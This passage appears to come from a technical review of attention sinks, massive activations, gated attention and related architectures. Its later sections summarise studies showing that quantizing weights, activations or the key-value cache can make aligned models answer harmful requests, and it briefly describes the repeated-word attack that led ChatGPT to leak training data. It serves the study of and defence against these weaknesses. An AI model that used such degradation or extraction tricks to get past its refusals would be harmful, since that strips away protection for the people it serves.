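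Gemma 3 also uses sandwich normalization, yet it has the highest activation values in the survey, so output normalization alone doesn't guarantee small activations. The learned scale may be the reason. The $\sqrt d$ bound holds only before that scale is applied, so a large scale, or steady additions over many layers, could still produce an enormous total. In Gemma models the peak does grow gradually with depth instead of jumping in one early layer. But none of these studies tested this explanation, and the survey compares finished models that differ in many respects.

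The results for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model family, are harder to reconcile. Qiu and colleagues found that massive activations disappear in these models and attributed this to a learned term in the attention that takes the place of a sink token. Chen, Tian and colleagues measured an activation of 43,008 in the 20-billion-parameter version, in a vector whose median entry was about 6. Qiu and colleagues averaged residual values over layers, while Chen, Tian and colleagues searched every component for its single largest value and found the overall maximum in the output of a feed-forward block. Averaging could hide a brief spike in one block, although it's unclear whether that accounts for the whole difference.

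## Attention sinks, gated attention and other attention variants

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest attention weight in 98% of heads. That token usually carries little information, and in many models it is a marker that opens every text. Researchers call a token that draws much of the attention regardless of its meaning an attention sink. In BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, sinks are often separator markers, and in image models they are patches of plain background.

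Models come to depend on their attention sinks. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* how Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in 2023 while trying to save memory by discarding the keys and values of old tokens. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude when they discarded those of the first few tokens, and keeping just four of these tokens returned it to its previous level.

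### Why softmax attention produces sinks

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head still outputs a weighted average of the value vectors when no token is relevant. The head can add almost nothing to the residual stream by putting almost all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Suppose an attention head is processing the third token of a text, and the first three tokens have the value vectors (0.1, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1).

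| Case | Attention weights | Gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | none | (2.03, 0) |
| First token's score raised by 6 | 0.995, 0.0025, 0.0025 | none | (0.11, 0) |
| Equal scores with a gate | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.05 | (0.10, 0) |

A gate lets an attention head scale down its output without changing its attention weights, whereas a head without a gate can produce a small output only by turning the first token into a sink.

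Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove a general version. Let the sink candidate's value vector have length at most $c_0$, and let every other value vector extend at least $c_1$ in some common direction. If the output is no longer than $\delta$, with $\delta < c_1$, then the weight on the candidate satisfies

$$p \ge \frac{c_1-\delta}{c_0+c_1}$$

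In the example, $c_0$ is 0.1 and $c_1$ is 3, so an output of length 0.12 or less requires a weight of at least 93% on the first token. The proof depends on the common direction. If the other two value vectors were (3, 0) and (−3, 0), equal weights would cancel them without a sink.

The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. Massive activations also help, because RMSNorm turns any vector containing one into almost the same input for the heads. Sun and colleagues found that the resulting keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the other keys, so the sink gets a high score whatever the text. The head computes values with a separate matrix, so the same token can have a high-scoring key and a negligible value vector.

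Sinks don't require massive activations, however. Sun and colleagues measured the sink ratio, which reflects how many heads give the first token a large share of their attention. The ratio was 46.0% in their standard 7-billion-parameter model, 44.7% with sandwich normalization and 61.0% with Dynamic Tanh. Both changes remove most of the peak activation, so the heads in those models distinguish the first token in another way.

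The training objective also affects how much attention the first token draws. Rizwan and colleagues trained softmax models with about one million parameters to find a value hidden in a sequence. The first token drew 31.6% of the attention on average when the loss covered every position, but 4.9% when it covered only the final answer. The models found the value about equally often (32.0% and 33.3% of the time, respectively). This fits the explanation above, because a model scored at one position has far fewer occasions to produce an output when there is nothing useful to read. But both versions did only slightly better than the 25% expected from returning any value in the sequence, so the result may not carry over to models that have learned their task well.

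Sun and colleagues found a related effect at 7 billion parameters, where leaving the first 1,024 positions out of the loss reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 13.0%. They conclude that sinks help attention heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction, and that a model trained only on long contexts needs this less.

### From clipped softmax to gated attention

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort proposed two remedies in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), whose subtitle speaks of "helping attention heads do nothing". Softmax never returns an exact zero, so a head can push unwanted weights towards zero only by making the differences between scores ever larger. Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

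$$a = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(z)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\; \zeta \ge 1$$

In the clipped softmax proposed in "Quantizable Transformers", setting $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$ makes any attention weight below about 0.029 exactly zero. The paper also proposes a gate on the attention output, which reduced both extreme attention and outliers in BERT and in image transformers. The main goal was to make models easier to compress.

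Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, brought the gate to much larger language models. In their preferred version, each head's output $o_t$ for token $t$ passes through a gate computed from that token's normalized vector $x_t$:

$$o'_t = o_t \odot \sigma(W_g x_t)$$

The gate multiplies each entry of the output by its own factor between 0 and 1. Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, using mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters (2.54 billion active per token) and conventional models with 1.7 billion. The mixture-of-experts comparisons used 400 billion tokens from a dataset of 3.5 trillion, and only one pair of the smaller models trained on the full dataset.

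In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, a drop of about 0.045 in loss. The gate added 201 million parameters, but extra size alone doesn't explain the gain, since adding the same number through extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A smaller gate, with one factor per head and 1.6 million parameters, reached 5.792. Gating the keys, or gating after the block's final matrix, barely helped.

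The gain was much smaller in the 1.7-billion-parameter models, where Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward blocks to keep the parameter count equal. Gating lowered perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404 with 400 billion training tokens, and from 6.180 to 6.130 with 3.5 trillion. The second difference is only about 0.008 in loss. For developers, the gate's effect on stability may be more valuable. In a 48-layer version trained on one trillion tokens, the ungated model diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated one finished with a perplexity of 7.078. The best ungated model, trained at a lower rate, reached 7.363.

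Qiu and colleagues tested which features of the gate remove sinks by measuring the attention to the first token in several variants of the 15-billion-parameter model. They also recorded the largest activation in each layer and averaged it over the layers.

| Variant | Mean gate value | First-token attention | Average largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
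| One factor per entry | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One factor per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Factors shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same gate for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

A gate removes sinks only if each head can nearly shut off its own output for a particular token. The gate on the values can't do this, because its factor depends on the token that supplies the information and is the same for every later token that attends to it. It still reduced the average largest activation to 125 while leaving 29.7% of the attention on the first token, so this is another case where large activations and sinks did not occur together.

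Removing sinks explains only part of the perplexity improvement. The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 left the sink almost unchanged but still produced nearly half the gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity. In ordinary attention, only a weighted average separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so for each head they act as a single linear map of limited rank. A gate between them makes the map more expressive. Normalizing each head's output with RMSNorm also adds a nonlinearity there, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847.

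Sinks may hurt performance when developers extend a model's context window. Up to 32,000 tokens, the gated and ungated models scored almost the same on RULER, a long-context benchmark (79.8 and 79.5). After Qiu and colleagues extended the window to 128,000 tokens by rescaling the position encoding, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest that the ungated model's sinks could not adapt to the altered encoding, but offer no rigorous explanation.

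The gate also shrinks some directions of the output more than others. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs share a component and become correlated. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) measured the gate's effect in a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters, after adjusting for the scale of each entry. The gate preserved 74% of the variance in directions closely aligned with the sink and 94.5% in weakly aligned ones. When they replaced the gate's separate factors for each entry with their average, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%, so most of the selectivity comes from gating each entry separately.

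### Tests by other groups

Sun and colleagues reproduced the gate's main effect in a conventional 7-billion-parameter model with different training data. They also varied the head dimension, which is the length of each head's query and key vectors.

| Change from the baseline | Sink ratio | Peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (32 heads, dimension 128) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Head dimension 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 10.5 |
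| Head dimension 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Head dimension 8, 512 heads | 11.0% | 1,205 | 10.7 |
| Input-dependent gate, per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Input-dependent gate, per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Input-dependent gate, one per token | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Fixed gate, per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Gate computed from position | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Gate computed from the token's embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

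Attention sinks become more common as heads grow wider. Sun and colleagues explain that a larger space leaves more room to separate the sink's key from all the others, which is necessary for a large gap in scores. The sink ratio was still only 11.0% with 512 small heads, which keep the attention block's total size constant, so the low ratio is not just a result of shrinking the block. Small heads are a poor remedy, though, because both models with eight-dimensional heads had clearly higher perplexity.

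The gating results agree closely with those of Qiu and colleagues. In both studies, sinks largely disappeared only when every head had a gate that responded to the current context. A gate computed from the token's original embedding wasn't enough, because that embedding is the same wherever the token appears. Sun and colleagues infer that a sink is a makeshift gate that heads learn when the architecture doesn't provide one.

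Rizwan and colleagues (September 2026) could not reproduce the effect in their one-million-parameter models. Gating reduced first-token attention only from 31.6% to 26.1%. The three ungated runs, which differed only in random seed, ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so they call the comparison inconclusive. They point out that their gates had hardly closed, with a mean value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model.

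Qiu and colleagues' experiment with the restricted gate supports this explanation. The gate's value could not fall below 0.5 and averaged 0.653, and first-token attention stayed at 45.1% even in a large, well-trained model. The small models also had little chance to learn when to close their gates, since each trained on only about 2.3 million tokens. The small-model result is weak evidence about gates in large models, but it does show that including a gate doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use it.

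### Learned sinks

OpenAI's gpt-oss models handle the problem inside the softmax. Each head has a learned number $b$, which enters the denominator as if it were the score of an extra token with a value vector of zero:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(z_{ts})}{\exp(b)+\sum_{r\le t}\exp(z_{tr})}$$

Here $z_{ts}$ is the attention score from token $t$ to token $s$. The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than one. With $b = 0$ and a score of −4 for each token in the earlier example, every token gets a weight of about 0.017 and the output is (0.11, 0). Evan Miller proposed the version with $b$ fixed at 0, often called softmax-plus-one, in a 2023 blog post.

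A learned sink works like a gate with one factor per head, controlled by the attention scores. Luo and colleagues show that softmax-plus-one multiplies all the ordinary softmax weights by the same factor. For a sink with learned logit $b$, the factor is $\sigma(\ln S_t - b)$, where $S_t$ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores over the real tokens. Although $b$ is fixed after training, the factor changes with the input, unlike the fixed gates that failed in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

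Developers could also drop the sum-to-one rule, for example by passing each score through a sigmoid separately. This removes sinks, but *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) found that removing the normalization across positions was not productive in models with 1.2 billion parameters. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu and colleagues link the known instability of sigmoid attention to its very large outputs at the start of training. Gates and learned sinks keep the softmax and let the head reduce its output, which may be why they are more widely used.

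### Which outliers remain in finished models

The same paper compares four open models and finds that changing the attention block removes some kinds of outlier but not others.

| Model | Attention design | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Softmax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Softmax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Gated softmax and linear layers | Weaker | None prominent | Yes |
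| gpt-oss | Softmax with a learned sink | None on real tokens | None in the layer averages | Yes |

All four models have outlier features, which fits Qiu and colleagues' view that such features work through RMSNorm to rescale the rest of the vector. A gate or a learned sink gives the softmax an alternative to attention sinks but does not change RMSNorm. The entry for massive activations in gpt-oss needs some caution, because the survey by Chen, Tian and colleagues did find one in the 20-billion-parameter version.

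The comparison can't show how much the gate contributed to the small activations in Qwen3-Next, because that model also replaced most of its softmax layers with linear attention. Qiu and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together in matched 2-billion-parameter models. The gate alone lowered the peak activation from 6,000 to 2,800. Replacing three of every four softmax layers with linear ones lowered it more, to 1,800, or to 1,100 with gates on the remaining softmax layers. A model with only linear attention had a peak of 510. Linear layers also lowered the loss, from 1.964 with softmax attention to 1.926 in the ungated mixture.

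The gate only halved the peak in these models, but it cut the peak about 19-fold in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Outlier features, which the gate doesn't address, may explain some of the difference, and so may the much higher learning rate of the 2-billion-parameter models.

### Hybrid models with linear attention

A linear attention layer doesn't compare each token with all the earlier ones. It keeps a matrix of fixed size, adds the product of each new token's key and value to it, and reads from it with the query:

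$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t$$

The factor $F_t$ controls how much of the old content the layer keeps. A linear layer's weights don't have to add up to one, so it can output almost nothing without a sink. Most developers still keep some softmax layers because a fixed-size matrix is poor at recalling exact details from a long text.

Massive activations return around those softmax layers. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied five kinds of linear attention in models where one layer in twelve uses softmax. Within each run of linear layers, the main sink token's activation peaked just before the next softmax layer in at least 99.4% of cases. When they trained 340-million-parameter models with a single softmax layer placed early, in the middle or late, the peak moved with it. This is good evidence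 that the softmax layer causes the peak.

The large values mostly disappear between spikes in models with few softmax layers, but persist as the number of softmax layers grows. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model based on a linear design called Gated DeltaNet, the activation between two spikes averaged 18% of the weaker spike's height when one layer in twelve used softmax, and 78% when one in three did. When every layer uses softmax, as in an ordinary transformer, the spikes merge into a long plateau.

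Su and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 published models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. Adding output gates to the softmax layers made the spikes much smaller but did not eliminate them, and the Qwen3.5 models, which already have such gates, also show the pattern. In six hybrids, deleting only the four largest spikes at the input of each softmax layer reduced average benchmark accuracy by a relative 22% to 64%. Linear attention thus confines the spikes to fewer layers, but the remaining softmax layers still rely on them.

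### Attention residuals

Attention residuals replace the plain sum in the residual stream with a softmax over earlier layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula. If $v_0$ is the token's embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$, then layer $l$ receives

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_{l-1}^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(q_{l-1}^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

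Each layer has a learned query vector $q_{l-1}$ that is the same for every token, but the weights still vary between tokens because the $v_i$ differ. The layer can give more weight to the earlier outputs that are most useful, whereas the plain sum weights them all equally.

Moonshot AI's Kimi team introduced the method and uses it in Kimi K3. To use less memory than storing every earlier output, one version groups layers into blocks and stores one sum per block. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model released in November 2026 that uses this version, with four transformer layers per block.

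The method adds a second set of weights that must sum to one, this time across depth. Luo and colleagues argue that this worsens sinks and outliers. They continued training existing models, including Llama 3.2 1B, with attention residuals. The original Llama model's activations had a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution (higher values mean more extreme outliers). After the change, kurtosis exceeded 100 in the first layer and stayed between 50 and 70 in the rest, and the first token became a stronger sink. They then tested several remedies on the modified model.

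| Attention in the modified Llama model | Average kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 91.7 | 84.4 | 8.98 |
| Clipped softmax | 3.3 | 14.2 | 9.05 |
| Gated attention | 4.4 | 14.9 | 8.26 |
| Softmax-plus-one over tokens | 3.1 | 13.8 | 9.07 |
| Softmax-plus-one over tokens and depth | 3.0 | 12.5 | 9.00 |

Changing only the softmax over tokens removed almost all the extra outliers in this model. The softmax over depth therefore seems to cause outliers mostly by increasing the pressure on ordinary attention. It mattered more in Phi-4, where softmax-plus-one over tokens lowered the largest activation from 38.0 to 18.7, and changing the softmax over depth lowered it further to 9.1.

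These models were trained with a plain sum before Luo and colleagues changed their connections, so a model trained with attention residuals from the start may behave differently. Rizwan and colleagues trained small hybrid models from scratch and found that attention residuals reduced the average largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9. First-token attention hardly changed, rising from 18.3% to 20.2%. But neither model learned its retrieval task, and both had only about a million parameters. Kimi K3 would be a far better test because it combines attention residuals with linear layers and gated attention. However, its technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

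## What outliers and sinks do to the safety of deployed models

Developers usually test a model's safety with its numbers stored at 16 bits each, but many operators then quantize the model, rounding those numbers to fit in 8 or 4 bits. Outliers could make a quantized model less safe by making the rounding coarser, which could in turn weaken the model's refusals. Researchers have evidence for each step but have seldom tested the two together.

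### Why large activations are hard to round

The simplest method uses one scale for a whole set of activations. If $M$ is the largest absolute value and each number gets $b$ bits, the levels lie $\Delta$ apart, and $x$ becomes $\hat{x}$:

$$\Delta = \frac{M}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{x} = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}(x/\Delta)$$

The divisor is 127 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. The ungated 2-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained peaked at 6,000, while Qwen3-Next peaks at 38.5.

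| Peak | 8-bit spacing | A value of 1 becomes | 4-bit spacing | A value of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47 | 0 | 857 | 0 |
| 38.5 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 5.5 | 0 |

With the larger peak, 8-bit quantization rounds every value below about 24 to zero. With the smaller peak, 8 bits preserve ordinary values fairly well, but 4 bits still round everything below 2.75 to zero.

Engineers rarely accept this outcome, and the best remedy depends on the kind of outlier. A separate scale for each token confines the damage from a massive activation to the few tokens that have one. An outlier feature is large at almost every token, so it needs a separate scale for each dimension, or channel, instead. Per-channel scales are awkward for activations because a matrix multiplication adds the channels together, and the hardware can't apply a different scale to each term afterwards.

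A common solution is to change the activations and the weights together before rounding. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, give the general form, with $W$ for the weights, $X$ for the activations and $T$ for any invertible matrix:

$$WX = (WT)(T^{-1}X)$$

Some methods change the activations and weights in ways that keep their product the same but may make them easier to round. SmoothQuant, one such method, shrinks the outlier channels and enlarges the matching weights. Dividing a channel by 100 turns 6,000 into 60 but makes the weights harder to round. QuaRot and SpinQuant use rotations to spread an outlier over many channels. In a vector with 2,048 entries, a perfectly even spread would turn one entry of 6,000 into 2,048 entries of about 133. The 8-bit spacing would fall from 47 to about 1, so ordinary values of about 1 would no longer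 round to zero, though their errors could be up to half their size.

Chen and colleagues measured the rounding error from a single 8-bit scale in eight open models, at the layer with the largest activations. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose peak activation is only 122, the signal-to-noise ratio was 29.1 decibels, so the activations had about 800 times the power of the rounding error. Most models with medium or high peaks reached 10 to 14 decibels, or 10 to 25 times the power of the error. Two other Qwen3.5 models had much lower ratios than the 0.8B model despite low peaks, so the peak is not the only cause. The ratio may also understate the damage, because outliers dominate it. A vector with one entry of 3,000 and 4,095 entries of 1 would still score 33 decibels if every ordinary entry were rounded to zero.

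### GatedNorm at 4 bits

Qiu and colleagues tested whether GatedNorm, a gate they add after RMSNorm, makes a model easier to quantize. They stored the weights and activations of three 24-billion-parameter models at 4 bits and averaged the scores on eleven benchmarks.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.7 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 53.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
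| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 54.8 | 53.4 | 53.6 |

Under SmoothQuant, the average score fell by 1.23 points with GatedNorm, 1.50 with gated attention alone and 2.76 with PreAffine. GatedNorm's 0.27-point advantage over gated attention alone is small for a comparison with only one model of each kind. The advantage was clearer on a multilingual test of school mathematics, where the score fell by 3.7 points with GatedNorm, 6.7 with gated attention alone and 7.7 with PreAffine.

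PreAffine lost the most even though it had cut the peak in the residual stream from 1,960 to 988. It recreates large values inside the normalization, so a low peak in the stream doesn't guarantee easy quantization. All three models also use gated attention, so there is no figure for an ungated model with prominent massive activations. More importantly for safety, the benchmarks only measure capability in knowledge, mathematics, code and languages, and a model can keep its capability while refusing fewer harmful requests.

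### Rounding only the weights

The 4-bit models that people run on laptops and phones often have rounded weights but unrounded activations, so activation outliers don't determine the spacing of the rounding levels. A large activation still magnifies the rounding error in any weight it multiplies.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies and found changes in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. But the 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. In a different test, which had the model continue a reply that already began compliantly, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from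 18.0% to 24.2% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B didn't change significantly in either test, and neither did any of the 8-bit copies after correction for multiple comparisons.

Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. Across six such versions of each model, the rate of harmful replies changed by an average of only 0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 points in Llama-3.2-3B. By contrast, scaling the real error up or down changed behaviour almost in proportion. The direction of the change therefore depended on the pattern of the rounding error, not on its size alone. At half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B already complied with harmful requests 5.8 points less often, but its perplexity on ordinary text had hardly changed, so an operator who checked only perplexity would probably have missed the shift.

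Other studies also find small average changes but large changes in individual models. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), small models refused on average 18.6% of safe prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The choice of model can affect refusal more than the precision does. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), refusal of harmful medical requests ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across five models at 16 bits, and no change from quantization was as large as that range. None of these results shows that outliers caused the changes. If outliers always made the rounding worse in the same way, refusal rates would be unlikely to rise in some models and fall in others.

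### Rounding the activations

In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 16 bits, rounded only the activations, and gave the model 520 harmful requests.

| Method | Bits per activation | Perplexity | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 8.05 | 0.19% |
| SmoothQuant | 8 | 9.56 | 41.92% |
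| SmoothQuant | 4 | 10.35 | 55.19% |
| OmniQuant | 8 | 9.85 | 33.46% |
| OmniQuant | 4 | 10.79 | 47.11% |

The 8-bit figures are surprisingly high. Qiu and colleagues saw only minor changes at 8 bits, and a 19% rise in perplexity under SmoothQuant suggests that this set-up added unusually large errors. The size of the effect may differ in other implementations.

Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to the activations of ten models. As the noise grew, the models answered more harmful requests while their perplexity was still fairly low. Their output became meaningless only at higher noise levels. The noise did most of its harm in the first few layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat these were layers 0 to 3, which include the layer where massive activations arise in the base model. The overlap may be a coincidence, since an early error has more layers to spread through.

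Evenly distributed noise was enough to weaken refusals, so outliers aren't necessary for that effect. They could still cause it in practice by making the rounding error large. When values share one scale, the error grows in proportion to the largest magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues show that larger errors of this kind lead to more harmful answers, until the model breaks down. But the researchers did not vary the outliers themselves.

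Wee and colleagues come closer to such a test by comparing quantization with and without rotation. They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and scored the models on SafetyBench, which tests knowledge about safety rather than refusal. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include GPTQ, a standard method for choosing the rounded weights.

| Method | SafetyBench | Average of 11 general tasks | Perplexity |
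|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 62.6 | 68.0 | 7.23 |
| Plain rounding | 37.5 | 34.9 | 118.39 |
| GPTQ | 36.6 | 36.5 | 60.80 |
| GPTQ with QuaRot's rotation | 54.8 | 63.0 | 8.81 |
| GPTQ with OSTQuant's learned rotation and scaling | 57.5 | 65.3 | 8.29 |
| The same, trained to preserve alignment | 60.1 | 65.5 | 8.41 |

GPTQ alone lowered the model's SafetyBench score by 26.0 points, and adding rotation restored 18.2 of them. Rotation works mainly by spreading outliers, so outliers probably caused much of the loss. But general ability collapsed and recovered along with the safety score, so this is evidence that outliers can severely damage a model, and much weaker evidence that they threaten safety specifically.

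The last two rows separate the two effects better. Both methods transform the activations in the same way, but Wee and colleagues trained the last one to stay close to the safety-tuned model and away from the version before safety tuning. General ability was almost the same, while the SafetyBench score rose by 2.6 points. Some of the drop in safety therefore came from the quantization method's objective, and a developer could reduce that drop without changing the architecture.

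### Rounding the stored keys and values

The most direct evidence on outliers and refusals comes from the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text, so operators have a strong reason to compress it. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the numbers in the cache in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They counted the requests that a model refused at full precision but answered after the rounding.

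With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3%, but its perplexity had already risen sharply at 6 bits. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.7% at 3 bits, even though its perplexity had risen to 31. Perplexity is therefore an unreliable warning of lost refusals, with both misses and false alarms.

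Xu and colleagues tested whether outlier channels caused the loss of refusals. In each model, they found the layer where rounding eliminated the most refusals. They rounded only that layer to 3 bits, first with one shared scale and then with a separate scale for each channel. Their measure, Per-Channel Reduction (PCR), is the share of the refusals lost with the shared scale that are kept with separate scales.

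| Model | Refusals lost with a shared scale | PCR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.9% | 92.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 33.3% | 87.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 23.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4% | 100.0% |

A formula for the rounding error explains why separate scales might help. Let $R_c$ be the range of values in channel $c$, $R$ the largest range of any channel, and $S$ the set of channels that matter for refusal. The average squared error in a channel is proportional to the square of the range its scale has to cover, so separate scales remove this fraction of the error in $S$:

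$$\mathrm{PCR}_{\mathrm{MSE}} = 1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2}$$

Here $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the average of $R_c^2$ over the channels in $S$. If those channels have a range of 2 and an outlier channel has a range of 40, separate scales remove 99.75% of the error. If the refusal channels are the outliers, separate scales remove almost none of it.

In all eleven models, separate scales prevented at least half of the lost refusals at the most sensitive layer. This links the loss to the channels' uneven ranges, as the outlier explanation predicts. The single-layer figures are rough, though. Gemma 2's perfect score is based on a handful of prompts, because few of its refusals flipped in the first place.

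Xu and colleagues then compressed the whole cache and tried a compromise that uses fewer resources, with one scale for every 64 neighbouring channels. On 520 harmful requests, it cut Gemma 2's loss at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7% and Mistral-7B's at 4 bits from 15.2% to 7.3%. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss only from 90.3% to 88.2%, but keeping the first two layers of that model's cache at 16 bits brought it down to 1.9%. Rotation made Qwen's refusals worse at 2 bits, so it was not a safe default either.

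The paper's explanation for models such as Qwen2.5-7B is less convincing than its measurements. Xu and colleagues argue that a shared scale already represents refusal features well when they lie in outlier channels, so separate scales can improve little, but in their conclusion they write that shared scales crush those same features. None of their models had a PCR below 50%, so the experiments don't include a clear case of what they describe.

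Some lost refusals have little to do with a shared scale. When Xu and colleagues used vLLM, a common program for serving models, with an 8-bit floating-point cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals in one format and 7.1% in another. It had lost only 0.2% under simulated rounding to 8-bit integers. Floating-point levels lie closer together near zero, so a large peak does less harm to small values, but these formats record fewer digits of every value, and Xu and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to the missing digits.

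### From architecture to refusals

An outlier channel in the cache differs from an outlier in the residual stream, but the two may be connected, since the tokens that carry massive activations have keys concentrated in one or two dimensions. Rounding the keys alone caused at least 76% of the damage in eight of the nine models where Xu and colleagues compared keys with values. However, they did not check whether the sink's keys create the wide channels.

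Peaks in the residual stream don't predict well how soon a model loses its refusals as precision falls. Qwen2.5-7B has a peak eight times as high as Gemma 2 9B's and lost its refusals much sooner, as the outlier explanation would suggest. But peaks rise with size in the Qwen2.5 family, and the 72-billion-parameter model kept its refusals at lower precision than the 7-billion-parameter model did.

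The claim that gated attention or GatedNorm would protect refusals in a quantized model is still an inference. Testing it directly would require training two models that differ only in a gate or a normalization layer, giving both the same safety training, quantizing them and comparing their refusals. Qiu and colleagues built suitable pairs but measured only capability, while Xu and colleagues measured refusals only in finished models that differ in many ways. The inference is reasonable for activations and caches that share a scale across channels, but weak for models in which only the weights are rounded.

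### Failures and attacks that involve attention sinks

Sinks can also cause problems at full precision. When a user asks a language model to repeat one word many times, it sometimes drifts into unrelated text. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT could reveal passages from its training data when this happened. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

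The attention formula shows how this can happen. Because the first token can attend only to itself, the first attention block returns its own value vector $v$. Suppose that a text consists of $t$ copies of one token, and that the value vectors don't depend on position, as in most current models. Then every copy has the same value vector, and the weights no longer matter:

$$o_t = \sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,v = v\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts} = v$$

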